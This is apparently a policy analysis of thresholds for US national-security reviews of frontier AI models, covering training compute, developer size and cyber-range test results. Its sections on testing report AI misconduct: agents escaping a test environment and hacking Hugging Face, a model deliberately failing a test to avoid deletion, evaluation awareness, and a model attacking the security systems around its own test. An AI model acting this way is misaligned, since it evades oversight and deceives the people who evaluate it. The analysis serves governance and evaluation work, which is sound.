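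Nesov's comment also illustrates how hard it is for outsiders to check training compute. He had earlier estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, and after Kaplan's article he considered a figure about a quarter of that. Both estimates were plausible given what outsiders knew about chips and prices, yet they lie on opposite sides of 10^26. An official would need the developer's own records, and under a voluntary framework the developer would have to agree to share them.

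### Distillation, fine-tuning and computing at time of use

A model can also become capable without a large training run of its own. In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. The teacher might take 5 × 10^26 operations and the student 5 × 10^25. Officials will at least know about the teacher if the same company trains both, but if another company builds the student from outputs it collected as a customer, its own training run may stay far below any threshold. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments dropped that language.

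Fine-tuning takes even less compute, typically under 1% of what the original training used, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A group could download an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and train it further on hacking with fewer than 5 × 10^23. Adding the two together, as California does, would raise the total by less than 1%. Biden's order partly dealt with specialised models by setting a lower threshold for biology. A lower threshold for hacking would be harder to write, because models learn to hack partly from ordinary programming data, which nearly every general-purpose model trains on.

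A third problem is that training compute does not include inference compute, the computing done when a model is used. Developers now improve results by letting a model work longer on each question, or by having it make many attempts and selecting the best. As *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains, a model below the threshold might therefore match one above it by using more inference compute.

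The model with 500 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 10^12 operations, to produce one token. If an attacker has it write 10 million tokens in each attempt to break into a system, a thousand attempts take about 10^22 operations, roughly one nine-thousandth of the model's training compute. An attacker who would fail to break into a difficult target in one attempt could succeed in a thousand.

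Adding inference compute helps only up to a point. A model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system of 2023, might not make good use of 100,000 times as much, and raising such limits takes considerable research. On one reasoning test, however, developers increased inference compute 10,000-fold and still saw improvement.

Including inference compute in the threshold would not work well, because the total depends partly on how long customers run the model, which the developer cannot know before release. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a possible compromise: covering systems above 10^26 operations of initial training and also systems above some smaller figure. But a smaller figure brings in more models that nobody will ever run for that long, and it gives up much of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

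### A figure that moves with the largest training run

A fixed threshold also covers more models each year as developers spend more, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts. One remedy is to peg the threshold to the largest training run so far. For example, a rule could cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as that run. If the largest run is 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a developer completes a run of 2 × 10^27 a year later, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, and companies whose largest runs are below that are no longer covered.

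This keeps the category small but, like any relative threshold, does not suit a government worried about a fixed level of danger. Suppose that serious hacking ability takes 10^26 operations in the first year, twice the threshold. If training becomes six times more efficient over the next year, another developer can then reach the same ability with 1.7 × 10^25 operations, one-twelfth of the new threshold. Growth in spending has raised the threshold while better methods have reduced the compute needed, so a moving threshold misses the second model by more than a fixed one would.

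A threshold tied to the largest training run also requires officials to know the size of that run, which developers rarely publish. A mistake would shift the threshold for everyone. If officials had relied on Sacks's figure of 10^27 and covered models within a factor of ten, they would have set the threshold at 10^26 and left out most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Developers would also find it harder to plan releases, because a competitor's larger run could change a model's status halfway through its training.

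Heim and Koessler discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the training method. If a developer's methods are six times as efficient as those of a reference year, 5 × 10^25 actual operations count as 3 × 10^26. This corrects for the problem that efficiency gains create for a compute threshold, which pegging the threshold to the largest training run makes worse. To calculate effective compute, though, officials need to know how efficient a developer's secret methods are. They would have to infer that from the finished model's performance, much as Ho and colleagues inferred the overall efficiency trend from benchmarks. By then officials could use the test results directly, and they would have lost the advantage of an early answer.

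Pretraining loss is another candidate. It measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training, so it reflects better methods as well as more compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and helps forecast a model's strength. But he pointed out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A threshold based on loss could therefore treat a model that is a mediocre programmer the same as one that is an expert hacker if both came from the same initial training run.

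The Center for Data Innovation prefers a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks rather than on inputs such as training compute. It wants Congress to have CAISI develop that definition and update it regularly.

### Rules attached to the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2025. Such a rule might apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is a fragile basis for regulation as methods change, and that many risks depend on how a company behaves, including how it protects its models and uses them internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation reached a similar conclusion in its May letter to the White House.

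A developer-based rule avoids several of the problems above. It would cover Anthropic whether a Claude model took 5 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^26 operations to train, whether or not the company had distilled the model, and however much computing its customers bought. The company would know whether it was covered well before it planned a release, and officials would not need to decide whether each monthly update was a new model. A rule could also cover models that a developer keeps for its own use.

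SB 53 combines a compute test with a revenue test, and a developer owes the full duties only if it meets both. The revenue test is meant to spare smaller companies. An earlier version set the figure at $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to a California Assembly analysis. If a company earned $10 billion last year but never trained a model above 10^26 operations, its revenue would not bring it under the law. The revenue test therefore narrows the law's coverage without correcting for what compute misses.

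Revenue is also a poor guide to what a young company can build. California counts the income of a developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year, so a start-up could raise several billion dollars and train a leading model before it had any revenue to count. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, tried to address this by adding other measures of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, $500 million in annual AI research spending, and more than 500 employees working on AI. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), a company would also need to do substantial AI research in the state and control systems above a capability threshold set by a new commission.

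The main weakness of this approach is that it misses small developers. A company with 20 employees that fine-tunes an open-weight model for hacking would fall below every financial threshold. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need further legislation (reproduced in ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

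Covering the right company also doesn't guarantee that the government hears about a dangerous event. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 was written for large developers like OpenAI, but the state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

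California is still deciding how widely to apply its rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026 led by Scott Singer, lists which companies to cover among the main decisions left in implementing SB 53. Eight days after the report appeared, the governor's office released recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies.

A developer-based rule would formalise what the federal programme already does, since CAISI's agreements are with named companies. But large developers also release small models, speech recognisers and minor updates that do not need a month of study by an intelligence agency. Officials would still have to choose which of a company's models to review, and the company's revenue or research budget would not help them choose.

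## Thresholds set by measured cyber capability

Officials can also test a model's hacking ability and set the threshold at a particular result. Such a capability threshold covers a dangerous model even if its developer is small or used little compute. Section 3(a) of the order suggests this approach, since it calls for tests of cyber capability.

The NSA's tests are classified, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, publishes results from its own. During 2026, these tests clearly separated the strongest models from weaker ones. But models soon beat even the hardest tests, and the scores depended a good deal on the conditions AISI chose.

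### How a benchmark becomes a threshold

Suppose officials worry that a model could let an unskilled criminal take over a company's network. They can't test the model on real companies, so they choose tasks that represent the harm, such as breaking into a simulated network. They then set the conditions, including the model's tools, its computing budget, the number of attempts, and whether the developer's safeguards are on. Finally, they decide how to score an attempt and what score makes a model covered.

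Each of these decisions can change which models are covered, even when the test stays the same. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, involves a 32-step attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos completed 22 steps on average and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. A rule covering every model that averages at least half the steps would include both, while a rule requiring the whole attack at least once in ten attempts would include only Mythos, which finished three times.

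Someone has to judge how much of an attack a model must complete to be dangerous, so the test results can't settle which rule is better. A model that stalls after 16 steps may still be very useful to a human hacker who can take over from there.

### Single challenges and unknown flaws

Capture-the-flag challenges are the simplest cyber tests. The model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". A computer can mark the answer, so testers can run many challenges cheaply. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges. A year later, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. AISI cautions that these challenges test skills in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts days or weeks.

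A benchmark is more useful for setting a threshold if it still has hard tasks left as models improve. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular on tests it ran with OpenAI, gives results on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real systems grouped by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in the autumn, solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra left 140 challenges unsolved, officials could still use the benchmark to rank a stronger model above it.

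Testers can also give a model real software and see whether it finds flaws that nobody knew about. This test is closest to what alarmed officials about Mythos, but it is hard to turn into a score. If the model finds nothing, it may be weak, or the software may not contain a flaw within its reach. Experts have to check whatever it finds. Once the maintainers patch those flaws, the next model is tested on different software, so the two models' results are hard to compare.

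OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests of this kind on a browser and an operating system whose makers had hardened them against attack. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both, and combined the browser flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web file.

Known flaws make scoring easier because testers know that a working attack exists, but the model may have read about them in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that uses known flaws. OpenAI was concerned enough about such contamination to build a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post.

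The fall from 100% to 39% may be due to memorised answers, harder flaws or both. With a cut-off of 50%, Astra would be covered under the old version but not the new one. Yet while taking the new version, Astra discovered two zero-day flaws and used them in an attack. A rule based only on the score would therefore have exempted a model that had just shown the capability the test was meant to detect.

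### AISI's simulated company networks

Simulated networks called cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. AISI estimates that one range, The Last Ones, would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos became the first model to complete it, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say how it would do against well-defended ones.

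AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path for models to find, so a model has to discover its own way in.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network as belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network has separate groups of Windows systems for corporate work, management and research. Its internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and software blocks attacks on individual machines. The model starts on a computer with hacking tools but has no account on the company's network. AISI gives it only an objective, which is to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research systems.

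On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had succeeded in every completed run.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Small and hardened |
| Way in | Planted by AISI | None planted |
| Defenders | None | Automated protection, but no people or AI responding |
| Successful models | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts (April) | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 runs; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed runs |
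| Unsuccessful model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol, in every attempt |
| Safeguards | Not stated | Off |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real company's network. It had no security team to notice the intrusion, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' password protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked the most recent patches. A misconfigured router also let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

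The router mistake weakens the result but doesn't invalidate it. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and never succeeded, so most of the difference between the models must come from their ability. The test can't show whether either Astra model would get past defenders who noticed it and fought back.

### The companies' own cyber thresholds

OpenAI already uses a capability threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has two levels called High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can develop working zero-day attacks that operate remotely against well-defended systems, or if it can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites, as OpenAI explained when it began preparing for such models. It reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

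- it can find zero-day flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI doesn't release a model rated High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model rated Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

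These definitions contain no score. To rate GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combined benchmarks with expert assessments, then judged whether the evidence met the description. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, the first time it had given a model that rating. AISI said that its Zero Energy results support the rating for both Astra models, though a network without active defenders is arguably not a hardened target. The definitions may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its framework in August.

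Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. The company's technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to Mythos Preview, covers cyber tests in a separate chapter from the evaluations under its scaling policy, judging by the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). This layout suggests that Anthropic uses cyber results differently from biological ones in its decisions, but it doesn't establish whether the policy includes a cyber threshold. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, it cited the flaws the model had found.

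A written description like OpenAI's still works when models become too capable for a particular benchmark, because testers can replace the benchmark and keep the description. Reasonable people can disagree, though, about what words like "many" and "hardened" mean. OpenAI can decide this for its own models, but developers that have to follow the NSA's interpretation would need it explained.

The NSA's decisions also have smaller consequences than OpenAI's. A Critical rating obliges OpenAI to protect a model throughout its development, while a covered designation leads only to an invitation to share the model. The NSA could therefore reasonably choose a lower threshold than Critical.

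### What a cut-off from April would cover in December

If the NSA had set its threshold in April at one complete run of The Last Ones in ten attempts, the threshold would at first have covered only Mythos. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics emphasised this, pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks.

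Cheaper models also improved, a trend already clear in August, when *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reported researchers' growing worry about them. By late October, OpenAI had a model at its Critical level that cost less than its equivalent in the previous generation, according to *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Pogorelec, 2026). By December, the April cut-off would therefore probably cover most new models from the leading companies, including some they don't sell as their best.

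Whether that is a problem depends on the purpose of the threshold. Many companies still have weakly defended networks, so a model that can take one over is as dangerous to them as Mythos was in April. But attackers can now buy several such models, so reviewing one more adds little protection. AISI predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models.

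The NSA could have raised the cut-off to Zero Energy, which would have covered both Astra models but not GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI rated Sol as High, and Sol was part of the GPT-5.6 release, which the government had asked OpenAI to limit to selected partners six months earlier, in June.

Zero Energy would not have remained a hard test for long either. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". If officials had needed five months to build a replacement, the leading models could have become too capable for it by the time it was ready.

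Officials could instead fix the level of ability, such as Mythos's in April, and change the tests as needed. To keep the level constant, they would have to run some of the same models on the old and new tests. This works poorly if the new test is much harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy put it below the Astra models, but they don't show how far below, or whether it is better or worse than Mythos.

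### Chance errors near the cut-off

A model that breaks into a network on one attempt may fail on the next, so a test result only estimates its ability. If the NSA wanted to cover any model that succeeds at least half the time, for example, it could run 20 attempts and cover the model if 10 or more succeed.

A model that would succeed 40% of the time over a very large number of attempts should not be covered, but it will reach 10 successes in about 24% of such tests. A model with a true success rate of 60% should be covered, but it will fall short in about 13% of them.

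These figures come from the binomial formula. If p is the true success rate, the chance of exactly k successes in 20 attempts is

C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. Adding the results for k = 10 up to k = 20, with p = 0.4, gives 24%. Adding those for k = 0 up to k = 9, with p = 0.6, gives 13%.

If the weaker model poses no serious risk, reviewing it takes up the developer's and the government's time without improving security. If the stronger model does pose a serious risk, the threshold misses a dangerous model. Officials can move the cut-off to reduce one of these errors while increasing the other, or run more attempts to reduce both.

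| Rule | Model with a 40% success rate is covered | Model with a 60% success rate escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 successes in 20 attempts | 24% | 13% |
| 8 successes in 20 attempts | 58% | 2% |
| 50 successes in 100 attempts | 3% | 2% |

A hundred runs on Zero Energy would cost about $17,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median, a small expense for an intelligence agency. Testers can do many of the runs at the same time. Tests that need experts are harder to repeat, because a specialist can't examine the same browser a hundred times.

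The rule also has to stop developers from repeating the test and relying on the lowest result. With three separate tests, the 60% model's chance of falling below the threshold at least once would rise from 13% to about 34%. Officials can prevent this by combining all the attempts into one score.

AISI's results for Mythos show how imprecise a score from ten attempts can be. The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the version AISI had tested first. A cut-off of five would cover the later version but not the earlier one, although both had the same name. The later version may well be better, but if the two were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the later one would still get six or more about 18% of the time.

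Chance matters much less when results are far from the cut-off. A model that succeeded half the time would have about a one in 4,000 chance of winning all 12 runs, so luck is very unlikely to explain GPT-6.2 Astra's result on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra's result needs slightly more care because its 11 successes are counted only against the runs that finished. A formal rule would have to state whether a run that stops early counts as a failure.

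### Tools, budgets and safeguards

Even with unlimited attempts, testers would measure only what the model did under their conditions. Trying to draw out its full ability, by giving it better tools and prompts or letting it work longer, is called elicitation. On The Last Ones, Mythos was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

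The token limit in a test can decide whether a model is covered. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped each run at 50 million, the limit it used for its harder single challenges in April, at least half the runs would have ended before the model succeeded, so a model that solved the network every time would have scored 50% at most, and perhaps much less.

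Attackers aren't limited to the testers' budget. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works on cyber defence for the US government, argues that testing a model without its surrounding tools and software "materially understates the risk". Zorz reports that AISI similarly cautions that better software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve on the Zero Energy results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

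Test results also depend heavily on whether a model's safeguards are on. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safety rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Testing with safeguards on could therefore make Astra look safer even though it is the model better at hacking. Those results would help officials predict what ordinary customers could do with a model. But someone who steals the model or gets around its safeguards can use its full ability, so a threshold for national-security risk should use results with safeguards off.

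Test conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to the models. In August, AISI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had acted against real people outside their assigned task. It had given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October with tighter controls on that access. A model tested with fewer tools than an earlier one may score lower without being less dangerous.

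### Models that recognise a test

A model may also notice that it is being tested and do worse on purpose, which specialists call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to protect itself.

Newer models often suspect they are being tested. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported on pre-release tests of models. In 96% of episodes in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. The test was not identified as a cyber test, and a model that considers this possibility may not act on it.

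Anthropic's investigators examined signals inside Mythos 5.2 to try to measure whether awareness of being tested affects what the model does. They found that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company didn't estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, officials can't correct a test score for awareness.

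Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, would mainly cause a cyber threshold to miss capable models. A model can't fake a working attack, so even if the Astra models knew they were being tested, that gives no reason to doubt that they could solve Zero Energy. Officials do have reason to be careful about clearing a model that failed, since it may have recognised the test and hidden its ability. A simulated network may be easy to recognise, since Zero Energy had no real users and none of the old, disorderly systems that most companies accumulate.

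Cheating can instead raise a score. OpenAI created tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of them, while Astra never did. If testers don't notice the cheating, the model gets credit for tasks it didn't solve. Officials might still want the threshold to cover a model that succeeds, because breaking into the system running its own test takes considerable hacking skill.

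### Access before classification

Under the order, the developer of a covered model may give the government access. With a capability threshold, however, officials need access first to test whether the model is covered. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, and needed OpenAI to provide a version with the cyber safeguards switched off, so a customer's account would not have been enough.

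The order's 30-day period is meant for models that have already qualified. The order ties its protections for developers to that period, so it is unclear whether they would cover a model that a developer hands over only for classification. If officials then find the model is below the threshold, the developer will have shown the government a model that it had no reason to share under the order.

Companies that have signed testing agreements with CAISI already provide such access. For a company with no agreement, officials would have to arrange access before they could answer its question.

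The NSA could instead share its tests and let developers run them. Companies would learn whether their models reach the threshold without handing them over, but they would be evaluating their own products. OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though it had to delay parts of the model's development and release, so a company will sometimes reach an unwelcome conclusion about its own model. Another company might stop testing once its model scored just below the cut-off, or use a smaller budget than a determined attacker would. Officials would need to set the test conditions and repeat at least some runs themselves.

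Developers also want to know before a model is finished whether it will be covered. Early tests can give some warning. OpenAI was able to say that Astra might reach the Critical level before it had enough evidence to conclude that it did. But an unfinished model may still improve before release, so a model that tests below the threshold early on could later cross it. Officials would have to choose which models to test using something easier to measure, such as training compute, and then test those models again near release.

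Testing need not take long. AISI spent four days on GPT-6.2 Astra, while the order allows up to 30 days for a full review. Building a network hard enough to test the model on took longer, and officials have to do that before the model arrives.

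## Burden on developers and coverage of national-security risks

Whichever measure officials choose, they may review a model that poses no serious national-security risk or fail to review one that does because it falls outside the threshold. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed models but more needless reviews, and raising it does the reverse.

A better measure than training compute can cover more of the dangerous models and fewer of the harmless ones. Suppose two harmless models each took more compute to train than a dangerous one. Any compute threshold low enough to cover the dangerous model also covers the other two. If the dangerous model scores highest on a hacking test, officials can set a cut-off on that test that covers only that model.

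### The price of catching one more model

An example with invented numbers shows how the two errors trade off. Developers release 40 models in a year, 4 of them dangerous, and each review delays a model's release by the full 30 days. With a low threshold, officials review 20 models and catch all 4 dangerous ones, and the delays total 600 days. With a high threshold, they review 5 models and catch 3 dangerous ones, and the delays total 150 days.

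The low threshold costs 450 more model-days and catches one more dangerous model. It is the right choice only if missing that model would do more harm than 450 model-days of delay. In general, a lower threshold is worth it when

extra reviews × days per review × cost of a day < extra dangerous models caught × harm each review prevents

If a day's delay costs $2 million, the left side comes to $900 million. The right side includes only the harm that a review would prevent, which may be much less than the harm the model could do. Suppose the fourth model has a one in ten chance of enabling a $5 billion attack, and a month's warning halves that chance. The review prevents $250 million of expected damage, so the low threshold isn't worth its cost. If the attack would do $20 billion of damage, the review prevents $1 billion and the low threshold is worth it. Two officials who agree on the chance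 that each model enables an attack could still want different thresholds if they disagree about how bad the worst attack would be.

The burden on developers depends as much on the length of each review as on the number of models. If each review took four days, as AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra did, the 15 extra reviews would add 60 model-days instead of 450.

### What a review costs a developer

The most obvious burden is the delay of up to 30 days. Developers could avoid some of it by submitting an early checkpoint (an intermediate version saved during training) and continuing to work during the review, but Nolan relayed reports that officials want near-final models. Testing those gives more accurate results, but leaves developers with little else to do before release while they wait.

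Losing a month's lead is a modest technical setback. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold a year. At that rate, a rival would need about 14% less compute to match the model at the end of the review than at the start. The commercial loss could be larger if customers sign up with whoever launches first, but no developer appears to have published an estimate of it.

Delay can also harm security. Trusted partners get the model only after the government's period of access, so a bank or browser maker may wait a month before it can search its own software for flaws with it. If attackers already have an equally good model, they can look for those flaws during that month.

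Developers might also lose the use of their own model during the review. Axios reported that employees "would be limited from accessing models" in that period, which Nolan took to mean the company's own staff. The phrase could also refer to government employees, since the same sources described secure storage and access logs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly used to build their successors. If Nolan is right, then, locking staff out of the best model for a month would delay the next model as well as this one.

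Developers also worry about their trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic's dealings with METR, an independent evaluator, give some idea of how much developers value such information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it wanted to remove details that could help other developers move faster.

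But METR's staff had seen that evidence. Anthropic was willing to show its secrets to an outside evaluator and objected only to publishing them. A classified government review could work on similar terms if nothing leaks. A leak from the government could do more damage than one from METR's assessment, because officials might hold models from several competitors at once.

Some of the work is roughly the same whatever the size of the company. Someone has to ask for a classification, arrange a secure transfer and answer officials' questions. If this occupies five people for a month, that is a twelfth of the staff at a company of 60 but less than a thousandth at a company of 6,000. These figures are also invented, since nobody seems to have published real ones. Small companies may also have no one with the security clearance needed to discuss the results of classified tests.

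The smaller developers in Nolan's report were more concerned about the secrecy and its effect on competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a report that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the August discussions. These companies have to pay lawyers to guess at terms that their larger rivals have read. However, Axios' sources expected the framework to exclude many companies with less advanced systems, so smaller developers may never face a review, and large ones would bear most of the cost of reviews.

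Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted a system "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's, according to Nolan. He may be right that it is more arbitrary, because developers can't see the threshold. How burdensome it is depends on how many models officials review and for how long, and neither number is public.

### How many models a compute threshold would cover

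Forecasts of how many models will exceed each compute threshold give some idea of the workload. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning made such a forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, using data on notable models released from 2017 to 2023. They projected the world's total computing power for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year, and estimated the share that would go to training released models. They then divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in the past.

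| Models covered | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations, total by end of year | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 operations, total by end of year | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 operations, total by end of year | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

Each cell gives the median forecast, with the 90% range in brackets. Reviewers would handle each year's new models, not the running total. Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2025 were 45 models above 10^25 and 7 above 10^26. Subtracting these from the end-of-2026 medians gives roughly 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026 and 17 above 10^26. At 30 days per model, full reviews would take about 960 model-days at the lower threshold and 510 at the higher one.

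The forecast is hard to check against 2026 because the leading developers generally keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI, the research group whose data Kumar and Manning used, has searched for large models from lesser-known developers partly by their benchmark scores. It counted a model as a candidate if the model scored at least as well as the weakest models known to exceed 10^25 operations. This method can wrongly flag a model that was trained efficiently with less compute.

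Anthropic's disclosure in December suggests that such mistakes could be large. backslashN quoted the company as saying that many of its 2026 models took "considerably less" than 10^26 operations. The number of models above 10^26 may therefore be lower than forecast, even though models became more capable. However, the database contains only notable models, which biases the forecast downward. The forecast also includes Chinese models whose developers would never join an American programme, and open-weight models, which the framework excludes.

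Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued from the disclosure that relying on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He expected the lower threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic has recommended since June, to affect his own company more than most because he believed it trained its models more efficiently than its rivals.

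Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would nearly double the number of new models covered in 2026, according to Kumar and Manning's medians. That may be acceptable if the developer only has to publish a report, which need not delay a release, but 10^25 could be too low for a 30-day review. Epoch AI projected that even the number of models above 10^26 would grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, and warned that this could make that threshold hard to use in regulation.

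### Whether the government could carry out the reviews

NIST had counted more than 40 CAISI evaluations by May 2026, which is about two a month since August 2024, or 24 a year. At that pace the centre could test the 17 new models forecast above 10^26 but not all 32 forecast above 10^25. The comparison is rough because some of the 40 evaluations may have been much shorter than a 30-day review, and because the order gives the benchmarking to the NSA, whose testing capacity is not public. In July, however, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited reports that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards.

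CAISI's budget is small for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Transformer puts it at about $15 million and reports that the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The two budget figures differ mainly because Transformer includes a government loan.

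The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants Congress to expand CAISI, estimated that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year and one able to do everything the administration has assigned to it would cost $84 million. The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million, but officials prepared it before Anthropic announced Mythos. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so CAISI's $15 million would pay for 43 of them if it spent nothing on computing or anything else. In the $84 million version, developing tests and standards costs $24.6 million, while running tests and monitoring the field costs $13.7 million. A lower threshold mainly adds to the cost of running tests, but officials have to develop hard tests even if they review only a few models.

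More money would not solve all of CAISI's staffing problems. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", but that testing experts are hard to recruit because they can earn more in private companies, FedScoop reported. ABC News reported departures from the centre and the lack of a permanent leader. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

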